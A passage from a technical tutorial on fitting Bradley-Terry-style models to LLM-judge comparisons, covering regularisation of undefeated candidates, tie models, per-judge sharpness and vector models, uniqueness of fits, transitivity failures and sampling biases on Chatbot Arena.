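| Kovuru and Jannu's penalty | 0.9998 | 7,300 to 1 | 1,545 |
| None | 1 | infinite | infinite |

We can't tell from the data which row is right. A judge that favoured A only 95% of the time would produce 60 wins in 60 in about one case in 20, and a judge that favoured A 99.99% of the time would produce them almost always. The results show that A is far ahead, but how far depends on the regularisation. The choice of regularisation matters even more for the losers, since B's weight is 0.021 in the top row and 0.00014 under the penalty.

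Regularisation makes little difference when every candidate has both wins and losses. In the original example, adding half a pseudo-win each way lowers A's weight only from 0.571 to 0.562.

Because their penalty determines the score of an undefeated newcomer, Kovuru and Jannu withhold the fitted score until an agent has 30 votes. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent with 60 wins and no losses would still pass. It would be safer to require at least one win and one loss, or to fit the model with two different penalties and flag any score that changes a lot. Comparisons with a stronger opponent would help more than further comparisons with the same weak ones because, as Kovuru and Jannu point out, a comparison that one side wins 90% of the time carries about a third as much information as an even one.

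### Three treatments of ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties. The most common solution is to count each tie as half a win for each candidate, as Elo ratings do in chess. The win equations stay the same, but s_j / (s_j + s_k) is now an expected score instead of a chance of winning. The fitted strengths describe a judge that settles every tie by tossing a coin. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls half-wins a heuristic and argues that giving ties their own probability is more natural.

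Rao and Kupper did this in 1967 with a threshold. The judge gets a noisy impression of the difference between two log-strengths, and it names a winner only if the difference is large enough. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out the resulting formula:

P(j preferred to k) = s_j / (s_j + κ s_k)

Here κ is at least 1, and its logarithm is the threshold. The chance that k wins has the same form with j and k exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If κ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

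In 1970 Davidson proposed a different formula, which *EigenBench* uses:

P(j preferred to k) = s_j / (s_j + s_k + λ√(s_j s_k))

P(tie) = λ√(s_j s_k) / (s_j + s_k + λ√(s_j s_k))

The tie parameter λ sets how readily the judge declares a tie. For two equally strong candidates the chance of a tie is λ / (2 + λ), so it is zero when λ is 0, one third when λ is 1 and one half when λ is 2. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, who judged one another's kindness. The fitted λ ranged from 1.15 to 1.62, which means that these judges would tie between 37% and 45% of the time on evenly matched candidates. ("Fitting several judges at once" explains how each judge gets its own λ.)

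In Davidson's model, the ratio of j's chance of winning to k's is s_j / s_k whatever the value of λ, so the decided comparisons follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. We can think of the judge as first deciding whether there is a winner and then choosing one. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a close relative of this model for verdicts on separate features, such as the work experience described in two cover letters. One part of its model gives the chance that the judge mentions a feature, which rises with the difference between the letters, and the other gives the chance that each letter wins on it. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't separate these two steps, because κ also affects the ratio of wins to losses.

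Newman's equations for fitting Davidson's model also show that it is close to counting each tie as half a win. They require each candidate's wins plus half its ties to equal the expected value of that sum, and the observed number of ties to equal the expected number. In a balanced round robin, both methods therefore rank the candidates the same way, and only the distances between their strengths differ.

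The distances can differ a lot. In the order-bias example in "Collecting the judgements" (14 wins for A, 5 for B and 16 ties), half-wins gave A odds of 1.7 to 1. Davidson's model gives 2.8 to 1 with λ at 1.91, and Rao and Kupper's gives exactly 2 to 1 with κ at 3. Both tie models fit the record perfectly, so we can't tell from these 35 prompts which is right. But only Rao and Kupper's model recovers the 2 to 1 odds the judge would give without order bias. It does so because A won in both orders only when it overcame the tripled odds B got from coming first, which is what κ = 3 requires. If all of a judge's ties came from order bias in this way, a Davidson fit would make the judge look more decisive than it was.

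With several pairs, we can test the two models against each other, because they predict different tie rates for unequal candidates. The table sets λ to 1 and κ to 2 so that both models predict a tie rate of one third for equal candidates.

| Ratio of strengths | Chance of a tie, Davidson | Chance of a tie, Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 to 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 10 to 1 | 22% | 12% |
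| 100 to 1 | 9% | 1.5% |

Real ties may fit neither pattern. On votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, Ameli and colleagues found that both models missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary with the pair of chatbots cut the error by two orders of magnitude. Extra parameters always improve the fit to the data they are estimated from, but a gain this large suggests that some pairs tie more often than their strengths would predict.

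*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes one procedure that fits all three models (Bradley-Terry, Davidson, and Rao and Kupper), with or without a prior, so trying more than one takes little extra work. Comparing published values takes more care because papers define the quantities differently. Newman writes 2ν where Davidson's formula above has λ. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) define an LLM's skill so that the difference between two skills is half the log-odds of a win against a loss.

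A tie also counts as a link in both directions for Ford's condition. If the undefeated A had tied one of its 60 comparisons, its strength would be finite under half-wins or either tie model. A single contradiction caused by order bias would have the same effect if the researcher recorded it as a tie.

### What a tie means

Half-wins and both tie models treat a tie as evidence that two candidates are close in strength. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang and colleagues argue that a tie mostly reflects the prompt. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were ties. They predicted each vote in order from the current ratings, then updated the ratings. When they skipped the update after every tie, their predictions for all votes, ties included, improved slightly. For an online version of Bradley-Terry, the average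 relative gain was 1.1%. On the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

They then had GPT-4.1 score the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings mattered much less. Ties were clearly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, and there they were still 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as normal.

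The finding about prompts is more convincing than the finding about gaps. In Davidson's model, ties become rarer only slowly as the gap widens. With λ at 1, a gap of 100 Elo points lowers the chance of a tie from 33% to 32%, and a gap of 200 points lowers it to 30%, or 0.9 times its level with no gap. If most gaps were this size, Davidson's model would predict nearly the same flat pattern. The finding about gaps is therefore stronger evidence against pulling two ratings together after every tie than against Davidson's model.

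Theory also gives a reason to expect ties to depend on the prompt. Hamilton and colleagues show how the Bradley-Terry model follows from the Rasch model, a standard model of exams in which the chance of passing depends on the candidate's ability and the test's difficulty. If exactly one of two candidates, j and k, passes, the odds that it was j are s_j / s_k, however hard the test was. Difficulty affects only how often both pass or both fail. Suppose one candidate passes an easy test 98% of the time and another 96% of the time. They get the same result on 94% of such tests. On a harder test, with pass rates of 59% and 41%, they get the same result 48% of the time. In both cases the stronger candidate wins about two thirds of the decided comparisons. If judges work like this, the tie rate mainly measures how hard the prompts are, and ignoring ties doesn't harm the estimated strengths.

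The criterion also affects how often judges declare a tie. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two chatbots at once and then compare them on several criteria. Ties made up 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. If the chatbots had all been equally strong, these rates would correspond to a λ of about 0.2 and 3.7. The conversations were the same, so the difference must come from the question. One explanation in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a post about the same project, is that the leading chatbots have reached a similar standard of safety. Another is that the criterion didn't apply to many of the conversations. Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and recommend conversations designed to bring out the quality in question. The many ties on deep ecology in *EigenBench* also support that explanation.

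Some ties also carry information about absolute quality. Voters on Arena can choose "both bad" as well as an ordinary tie, and researchers disagree about how to treat these votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out and counts the other ties as half-wins. Kovuru and Jannu record "both unacceptable" under its own label but treat it as a tie in the fit because it expresses no preference. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) models these votes by extending Rao and Kupper's model with an imaginary bad model whose log-strength is zero. A "both bad" verdict then becomes more likely as both candidates get weaker. The imaginary model also gives the scale a fixed point, which wins and losses alone can't provide. The paper's tie parameter depends on the prompt, which is consistent with the results from Tang and colleagues.

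To see how much irrelevant prompts can matter, return to the running example and add 30 of them to each pair, with the judge declaring a tie every time. Its opinion of the candidates has not changed. If we drop the ties, the strengths are still in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and A's weight is still 0.57. Davidson's model gives 3.84 : 1.96 : 1 and a weight of 0.56. Half-wins give 1.89 : 1.38 : 1 and a weight of 0.44, so they make a judge with clear preferences look nearly indifferent. (These weights are simply each strength divided by the total. "Turning strengths into a row of the trust matrix" covers a formula that also takes ties into account.)

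The best treatment therefore depends on where the ties come from. Davidson's model is a sensible default when many prompts are easy or irrelevant, and Rao and Kupper's suits a judge that can't detect small differences or whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. Most real records probably contain both kinds of tie. A researcher who records the reason for each tie, or at least marks the ones that began as contradictions, can count each kind, but this is impossible once the data file stores ties only as half-wins.

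## Fitting several judges at once

Suppose B and C now judge as well, again with 30 comparisons per pair and no ties. B prefers its own answers to A's, and C has no preference among the three.

| Judge | A against B | B against C | A against C | Strengths of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 10 | 20 to 10 | 24 to 6 | 4, 2, 1 |
| B | 10 to 20 | 24 to 6 | 20 to 10 | 2, 4, 1 |
| C | 15 to 15 | 15 to 15 | 15 to 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
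| All three | 45 to 45 | 59 to 31 | 59 to 31 | 1.9, 1.9, 1 |

The strengths for A, B and C as judges come from separate fits, one per judge. The bottom row comes from a single fit to all 270 comparisons, as if one judge had made them. Between these extremes, a model can share some parameters across judges and let others differ. The table below gives four options, each with the log-odds that judge i prefers candidate j to candidate k.

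| Option | Log-odds of j over k for judge i | Free numbers, 8 models | Free numbers, 37 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | θ_ij − θ_ik | 56 | 1,332 |
| Pooled fit | θ_j − θ_k | 7 | 36 |
| Shared strengths, own sharpness | γ_i (θ_j − θ_k) | 14 | 72 |
| Vectors of length 2 | u_i · v_j − u_i · v_k | 26 | 142 |

The parameter counts are for the case where every model is both judge and candidate. They exclude tie parameters and include only what comparisons can determine. For N models and vectors of length d, with d < N, the count is d(2N − 1 − d).

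### What each option assumes about disagreement

Separate fits allow judges to disagree in any way, but each judge's row is estimated without the other judges' data. Each judge's own results therefore have to satisfy Ford's condition, that a chain of wins leads from every candidate to every other. Chang and colleagues used separate fits for seven people who judged the kindness of eight models. Each person gave about 400 verdicts, which were used to estimate seven strength ratios and a tie parameter. Those verdicts came from only about 50 prompts with eight criteria each, so on average a person read fewer than two pairs of answers for each of the 28 pairs of models.

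The pooled fit assumes that judges disagree only by chance. It needs the least data, because only the combined results have to link the candidates. In the example it makes A and B equally strong, which matches neither judge A's preferences nor judge B's. We can't tell from the pooled strengths whether the judges saw no difference between A and B or had opposite preferences.

The third option uses the same candidate strengths for all judges but gives each judge i a sharpness, γ_i, which sets how strongly the judge responds to differences in strength. If one candidate is twice as strong as another, a judge with a sharpness of 1 prefers it at 2 to 1, one with a sharpness of 2 at 4 to 1, and one with a sharpness of 0.5 at 1.4 to 1. A judge with a sharpness of 0 is equally likely to choose either candidate. Doubling every sharpness and halving every log-strength would leave these preferences unchanged,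 so the scale needs a convention, such as making the sharpnesses multiply to 1.

The win equations now become

Σ γ_i × (wins of j with judge i) = Σ γ_i × (expected wins of j with judge i)

where the sums run over judges, so a verdict counts in proportion to the judge's sharpness. To find a judge's sharpness, take the winner's log-strength minus the loser's in each of its comparisons and add these up. The sharpness is the value at which the expected total equals the observed one. Since each equation depends on the answer to the other, the usual method is to start from the pooled fit and improve the strengths and sharpnesses together.

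In the example, C gets a sharpness of zero, and A and B get equal sharpness. Setting theirs to 1 gives strengths of 2.75, 2.75 and 1. C's coin tosses no longer pull the strengths together, but the dispute between A and B still looks like a draw. With only one sharpness per judge, the model can't have one judge prefer A and the other prefer B unless one sharpness is negative, which would also reverse that judge's opinion of C.

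*EigenBench* allows such disagreements by giving each judge a vector u_i and each candidate a vector v_j, both lists of d numbers. The log-strength of candidate j for judge i is the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Two entries per vector are enough for the example. The candidates' vectors can be (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C, and the judges' vectors (1.39, 0.69) for A, (0.69, 1.39) for B and (0, 0) for C. Judge A's log-strengths are then 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the logarithms of 4, 2 and 1. The vectors also reproduce the other two judges' strengths exactly.

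With d = 1, this is the sharpness model, except that a sharpness can be negative. With d = N − 1 or more, the vectors can reproduce any set of strengths for each judge, so the result is the same as fitting each judge separately. Values in between limit judges to disagreeing in only a few ways, so data from the other judges can help estimate each judge's row.

Each judge also has its own tie parameter λ_i, regardless of the length of the vectors. When Chang and colleagues fitted the seven people together with eight language models, λ ranged from 0.37 to 7.54. The judge with the lowest λ would call a tie between equally strong candidates 16% of the time, and the judge with the highest would do so 79% of the time. The people were far more likely to call ties than the models, so a single shared λ would have fitted both groups badly.

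### Does sharpness improve the ranking?

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested the sharpness model, which they call BT-σ, on eight small open-weight language models. Their σ is 1/γ, so a sharp judge has a small σ. Their main data set was SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Every judge compared every pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each choice, not only its verdict. In a "soft" fit, a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss. If all judges compare the same pairs, a pooled soft fit gives the same strengths as averaging the judges' probabilities before fitting.

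The table gives the rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four criteria.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average win probability, no model | 45.15 |
| Pooled fit, verdicts only | 47.34 |
| Pooled fit, probabilities | 49.40 |
| Own sharpness, probabilities | 50.50 |
| Best single judge (Gemma 2 9B), probabilities | 50.40 |

Sharpness added 1.1 points to the pooled soft fit. Most of the gain came from coherence, which rose from 53.94 to 57.38, while consistency fell slightly. Calibrating each judge against the human scores did no better, with an average of 50.16, even though Qian and colleagues calibrated on the test data. A separate sharpness for each criterion raised the average only to 50.64.

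However, the whole panel barely beat Gemma alone, and it did worse than Gemma on Topical-Chat, a set of 60 dialogues with six possible replies each. The sharpness model improved on pooling there too (59.92 against 58.50), but Gemma alone scored 63.66. Nobody would know in advance to pick Gemma, so the sharpness model is useful mainly because it protects against bad judges. The choice of panel mattered more than the method. On Topical-Chat, one panel of three judges scored 58.96 with simple pooling, while a panel of seven scored only 55.13 with the sharpness model.

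Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, studied the same model using verdicts alone. They prove that the verdicts determine every strength and sharpness, apart from the choice of scale, if there are at least two judges, any judge can be given any pair, and the candidates are not all equally strong. Sharpness can therefore be meaningful even when judges don't report probabilities, although Qian and colleagues describe it as meaningful only when they do.

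Xu and colleagues then simulated judges of known sharpness, with 10 to 100 candidates and 5 to 20 judges. For each setting they generated 500 data sets and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true log-strength. The sharpness model's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The pooled fit's intervals contained it less often, and even less often as the data grew, because the estimates converged on wrong values while the intervals narrowed.

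In this simulation, though, the pooled fit gets the order right but the distances wrong. The judges differed only in sharpness, and apart from a few starting comparisons, each was equally likely to get any pair. A stronger candidate therefore has a better chance than a weaker one with every judge. With enough data it wins more often and, because the design is nearly balanced, gets a higher pooled strength. Pooling is riskier when sharp and blunt judges see different pairs, or when there is too little data for the blunt judges' noise to average out.

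On real data, the sharpness model did improve the ranking. Ten language models judged about 10,000 comparisons between 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation with a fit to human votes was 0.9955 with sharpness and 0.9699 without it. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, although its score of 0.728 was almost the same as Claude-v1's 0.725.

The gain was larger on a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, where the rank correlation rose from 0.8316 to 0.9212. Here the reference was the sharpness model's own fit to the full data, which gives that model an advantage. The fitted sharpnesses ranged from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, so one verdict from Kimi counts as much as 76 from the DeepSeek model. If one candidate is twice as strong as another on the shared scale, Kimi picks it at odds of about 11 to 1 and the DeepSeek model at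 1.03 to 1.

Xu and colleagues also report narrower confidence intervals for 45 candidates and 18 judges, with an average width of 0.185 compared with 0.211 for pooling. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores also moved closer together. The gap between the best and worst candidates shrank from 2.21 to 1.84, so the average interval became slightly wider relative to that gap. Intervals in the middle of the table narrowed relative to the gap, but the top candidate's interval widened from 0.22 to 0.30.

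Estimating sharpness also takes data. Xu and colleagues found that when the total number of comparisons was small, adding judges could make the ranking worse because each judge contributed too few. *AGORA* (2026) deals with small data sets in a related model for judges that give marks. Its prior pulls each judge's sharpness towards zero, but barely changes it when the data clearly show that the judge is informative.

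### Judges that sometimes flip the answer

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, had a different kind of bad judge in mind. Some paid online workers answer at random, and others misunderstand the question and answer it backwards. Their model, Crowd-BT, assumes that each judge first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry formula, then reports it correctly with probability η_i and reports the opposite otherwise:

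P(judge i prefers j to k) = η_i p + (1 − η_i)(1 − p), where p = s_j / (s_j + s_k)

A judge with η = 1 is an ordinary Bradley-Terry judge. One with η = 0.5 answers at random, so its verdicts have no effect on the strengths. If η is below 0.5, the judge's verdicts count as evidence for the opposite. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents this formula alongside a model with a sharpness parameter that can be negative, which can also represent a judge that answers backwards. Xu and colleagues allow only positive sharpness.

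The two models differ most on very unequal pairs. The table shows how often a judge prefers the stronger candidate.

| Ratio of strengths | Flips one answer in five (η = 0.8) | Half as sharp (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 10 to 1 | 75% | 76% |
| 100 to 1 | 79% | 91% |

A blunt judge still gets obvious cases right, but a judge that flips answers is never right more than 80% of the time, even on obvious cases. Xu and colleagues argue that sharpness suits language models better, because they rarely behave like hostile workers and mostly vary in how well they detect small differences. That seems right for most errors, but a model that sometimes confuses the labels of the two answers would also make mistakes on easy pairs, and we could detect this from its record on those pairs.

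On SummEval, Crowd-BT reached a correlation of 48.35, compared with 50.50 for the sharpness model. But Crowd-BT can use only the judges' verdicts, while the sharpness model also used their probabilities. When Qian and colleagues fitted their own sharpness model to verdicts alone, its average correlation over the four criteria was 48.31. The advantage therefore came from the extra information, and this test is no reason to prefer either account of judge error.

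In Crowd-BT, if we replace every η with 1 − η and reverse the ranking, all the predictions stay the same, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether most judges are right or most are answering backwards. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the fit with every η at 1, which in effect assumes that most judges are right. Requiring positive sharpness resolves the same ambiguity in the other model.

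### A sharp judge can be wrong

The methods in this section can't establish whether a judge is correct, because their only data are the judges' own verdicts. Qian and colleagues found that sharper judges' preferences tended to form fewer cycles, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight judges on SummEval. The rank correlation between sharpness and agreement with the human scores was lower, at 0.86, and on Topical-Chat it was only 0.60. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and could be very sharp. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't distinguish a majority that shared such a bias from a correct majority. Xu and colleagues warn against reading sharpness as "objective correctness".

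Consistency alone doesn't guarantee a high sharpness either, because the model measures each judge against the shared strengths. Suppose two judges both have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and a third has 1, 2 and 4. All three are equally consistent, but if sharpness can't be negative, the best fit follows the two that agree and gives the third a sharpness of zero. Qian and colleagues say that their method can give more weight to a consistent minority, but this happens only if the minority is sharp enough, compared with the majority, to pull the shared strengths towards its own view. For a contested value such as conservatism, a sharpness near zero may simply mean that a judge has a different view of what the value requires.

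Sharpness also doesn't correct errors that judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on items with known answers and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The sharpness model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the strengths, so it would treat nine matching errors as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

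### How long should the vectors be?

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a disagreement that sharpness can't represent. One of three judges, an expert programmer, prefers correct but terse code to polished code with a subtle fatal bug, while the other two prefer the polished code. When their judgements are pooled, the correct code wins only 31% of the time, and collecting more comparisons only reduces the uncertainty around the wrong answer.

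Their model splits each judge's log-strengths into a shared part, multiplied by the judge's sharpness, and a remainder for disagreement. The shared part is the average of the judges' log-strengths, and the remainder is uncorrelated with it. For our three assistants, the shared strengths are 2, 2 and 1. Judges A and B both have a sharpness of 1.5, and judge C has 0. Judge A's remainder multiplies assistant A's strength by 1.41 and divides assistant B's by 1.41, and judge B's remainder does the reverse. Raising the shared strengths to the power 1.5 and then applying judge A's remainder gives back judge A's strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Assistants A and B are still tied in the shared strengths, but the remainders show that judge A prefers assistant A and judge B prefers assistant B.

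On four real data sets, this model predicted held-out comparisons better than pooling or sharpness alone, especially when the judges' disagreements mattered. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) also assumes that a few dimensions can describe people's different tastes, and derives error bars for individual and combined rankings.

*EigenBench* doesn't separate consensus from disagreement in this way, which makes its vectors harder to interpret. We can rotate all the vectors together, or double one coordinate of every judge's vector and halve the same coordinate of every candidate's, without changing any inner product. In the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku playing 20 historical figures, the judges' vectors ran from secular figures such as Feynman and Lenin to Pope Francis. Distances and angles in that plot depend on the choice of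 axes, although the fitted differences between the judges don't. The constraints that Yu and colleagues impose leave only the choice of signs free.

To choose d, Chang and colleagues fit the model with several values and keep the one that best predicts comparisons left out of the fit. The best value is often d = N, though d = 2 predicts almost as well in small groups of models. In their largest run, with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, predictions improved until about d = 30 and then levelled off, with no sign of overfitting.

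A value of 30 is very close to fitting each judge separately, since by the formula above it leaves 1,290 free numbers out of a possible 1,332. So judges in a large and varied group evidently differ in many ways, and forcing them into a few dimensions has little benefit.

This doesn't mean that kindness has 30 aspects, because self-preference can also add dimensions. If each judge gave its own answers a bonus, the table of log-strengths would have an extra amount in a different column for each judge. Reproducing that pattern exactly takes N − 1 dimensions, even if the judges agree about everything else. Refitting without the models' verdicts on themselves would show how much of the gain comes from self-preference.

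The test also depends on which comparisons are left out. If some of a judge's 16 verdicts on the same two answers are in the fit and others are in the test, a model with many dimensions can score well by learning what the judge thought of those two answers. Leaving out whole prompts avoids this.

### Is there only one best fit?

Chang and colleagues argue in *EigenBench* that the trust matrix doesn't depend on which best-fitting set of vectors the computer finds. They point out that the likelihood depends on the vectors only through the differences in log-strength, u_i · (v_j − v_k), and cite Zermelo's proof that the Bradley-Terry model has a unique maximum. Different sets of vectors may then fit equally well, but they must give the same strength ratios and so the same trust matrix.

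This argument treats each judge's differences as free to take any values, which is true when d is at least N − 1. The problem then splits into one fit per judge. Zermelo's proof doesn't cover ties, but the gap is easy to fill. As a function of the log-strengths and the logarithm of λ, the log-likelihood of Davidson's model is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so it can't have two separate peaks. If a judge's wins satisfy Ford's condition and it has declared at least one tie, there is exactly one best set of strength ratios and one best λ. (If it never ties, the best λ is zero.)

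The condition applies to each judge separately. Yu and colleagues assume in their main analysis that each judge's own comparisons connect all the candidates. With 37 candidates, a judge may well have preferred one of them every time, even if other judges did not, and then no finite maximum exists for that judge. Chang and colleagues train until the loss levels off, after about 15 passes through a data set of 100,000 comparisons, and add no penalty for large values. The fitted strength of an undefeated candidate therefore depends partly on when training stops.

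For small d, the uniqueness argument fails even with perfect data. Averaging two tables that can each be described with one dimension usually gives a table that requires two, so the set of possible fits is no longer convex, and a concave function can have more than one peak on it.

For example, suppose two judges compare four candidates, W, X, Y and Z. Judge 1 gives them strengths of 4, 1, 2 and 2, and judge 2 gives them 2, 2, 4 and 1. Each judge compares every pair 30 times, and the results match its strengths exactly. With d = 1 there are two best fits. One reproduces judge 1's results exactly and treats judge 2's choices as coin tosses, and the other does the opposite. Both have a log-likelihood of −237.0, while a compromise that gives the judges equal sharpness is slightly worse, at −237.3. The two best fits would produce very different trust matrices, and the data provide no basis for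 choosing between them. With d = 2, the vectors can reproduce both judges' results exactly, so this problem disappears.

Real data will rarely balance so neatly, but a fit with small d that starts from random values, as this one does, can still stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Running it from several starting points and comparing the trust matrices is an easy check. Choosing d = N mostly avoids the problem, but it can still affect two-dimensional vectors fitted for plotting.

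The appendix of *EigenBench* also has an error in its formula for the chance of a tie, which matters to anyone programming the model from it. The main text uses Davidson's weights of s_j, s_k and λ√(s_j s_k) for a win, a loss and a tie. If θ is the log-strength of j minus that of k, dividing all three weights by s_k gives e^θ, 1 and λe^(θ/2). The appendix has (λ/2)e^θ for the tie instead.

The formula in the appendix can't be right, because the chance of a tie would then depend on which candidate we call j. If λ is 1 and the two candidates have strengths of 4 and 1, the correct formula gives a 29% chance of a tie whichever one is j. The appendix's formula gives 29% if j is the stronger candidate and 9% if j is the weaker one. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about uniqueness, but a program that used the printed formula would fit the wrong strengths.

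## Checking whether one strength per candidate is enough

The win equations give every candidate a strength even if the judge doesn't follow the rule they assume, that odds multiply along a chain. Hamilton and colleagues retell Jech's 1983 argument for this rule. Suppose we can compare A with C only through B. We favour A if A beats B and B beats C, favour C if both results go the other way, and otherwise reserve judgement. The odds of favouring A over C are then the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare teams that haven't met, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. The rule is a reasonable way to estimate a missing comparison, but a judge that compares A and C directly may give different odds.

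### Odds that fail to multiply without any cycle

A much weaker condition is that preferences don't run in a circle. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if a judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means that it prefers A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B, and at least as often as it prefers B to C. The Bradley-Terry model implies both conditions, but preferences can satisfy both without fitting the model. In the table, the judge prefers A to B and B to C two times in three, and only its rate for A over C varies.

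| A preferred to C | Odds multiply | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| 67% | no | yes | yes |
| 55% | no | no | yes |
| 33% | no | no | no |

A judge can follow the Bradley-Terry model on every prompt and still break the multiplication rule overall, if the prompts are of different kinds. Suppose a judge's strengths for A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1 on half the prompts, and equal on the other half. A beats B 75% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, which makes 62.5% overall, or odds of 5 to 3. B beats C equally often. Multiplying the two odds gives 25 to 9, so the rule predicts that A beats C 73.5% of the time. The true rate is the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%.

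The harm here is small. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted strengths are about 2.5, 1.6 and 1, and every predicted win rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. We would need about 1,700 comparisons per pair for a 50% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the usual 5% significance level.

### A cycle, and a ranking created by the schedule

Now suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 to 10. Every candidate has 30 wins, so all three fitted strengths are equal, as they would be for a judge that tosses a coin. We therefore can't tell from the strengths alone that this judge has a preference within each pair.

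A judge can produce such a record even if it is consistent on each kind of prompt. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the judge always ranks the candidates A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. It will prefer A to B on two prompts in three, B to C on two in three, and C to A on two in three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with kinds of prompt in place of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

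Combining several criteria can have the same effect. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters choosing the better language model, and concludes that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency are combined. It counts a subject as cyclic if any three of six measures produce a cycle, which makes cycles easy to find.

Equal strengths at least don't rank anyone unfairly. If the judge compares A with B ten times as often, with the same preferences, the record for that pair becomes 200 to 100, and the fitted strengths become about 1.34 for A, 1 for C and 0.75 for B. A then leads B by about 100 Elo points and ranks above C, even though C beats A two times in three. If the extra comparisons had been between B and C, B would have come first. The schedule alone created this ranking, and collecting more data on the same schedule would only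 make it look more certain.

An uneven schedule can also reverse an order that contains no cycle. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give an example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong transitivity. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and would do at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But the schedule contains only four pairings. Player 3 meets only player 5, the weakest, and beats it 99% of the time. Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but they never meet. The only link between them is player 4, which loses to player 2 70% of the time and beats player 5 51% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the fit gives player 3 odds of about 41 to 1 over player 2.

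### Uneven sampling on a real leaderboard

On Arena, strong models tend to be compared with other strong models. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how often each company's models appeared on Arena. Some of the researchers had entered their own models and thought one of them was appearing too rarely. Between January and March 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, without notice, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names.

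Singh and colleagues then simulated the effect of removing a model. Four invented models compete on two tasks, and the mix of tasks shifts halfway through. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. If D is removed before the shift, its old losses still count, but it misses the new mix, where it could do better. This changes the final order of all four models.

In another simulation, the results for seven models follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but a sparse set of pairings puts the lower four in the wrong order. Because the results follow the model, the error must come from too few comparisons or from missing links between groups, and more comparisons between suitable pairs would fix it. In the simulation with two tasks, more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Both simulations use invented win rates, so they are evidence that removals can change a ranking,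 but not of how much removals changed the real one.

Singh and colleagues also criticise private testing, in which a company enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from it. This bias would remain even if every voter followed the Bradley-Terry model.

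### Residuals and held-out pairs

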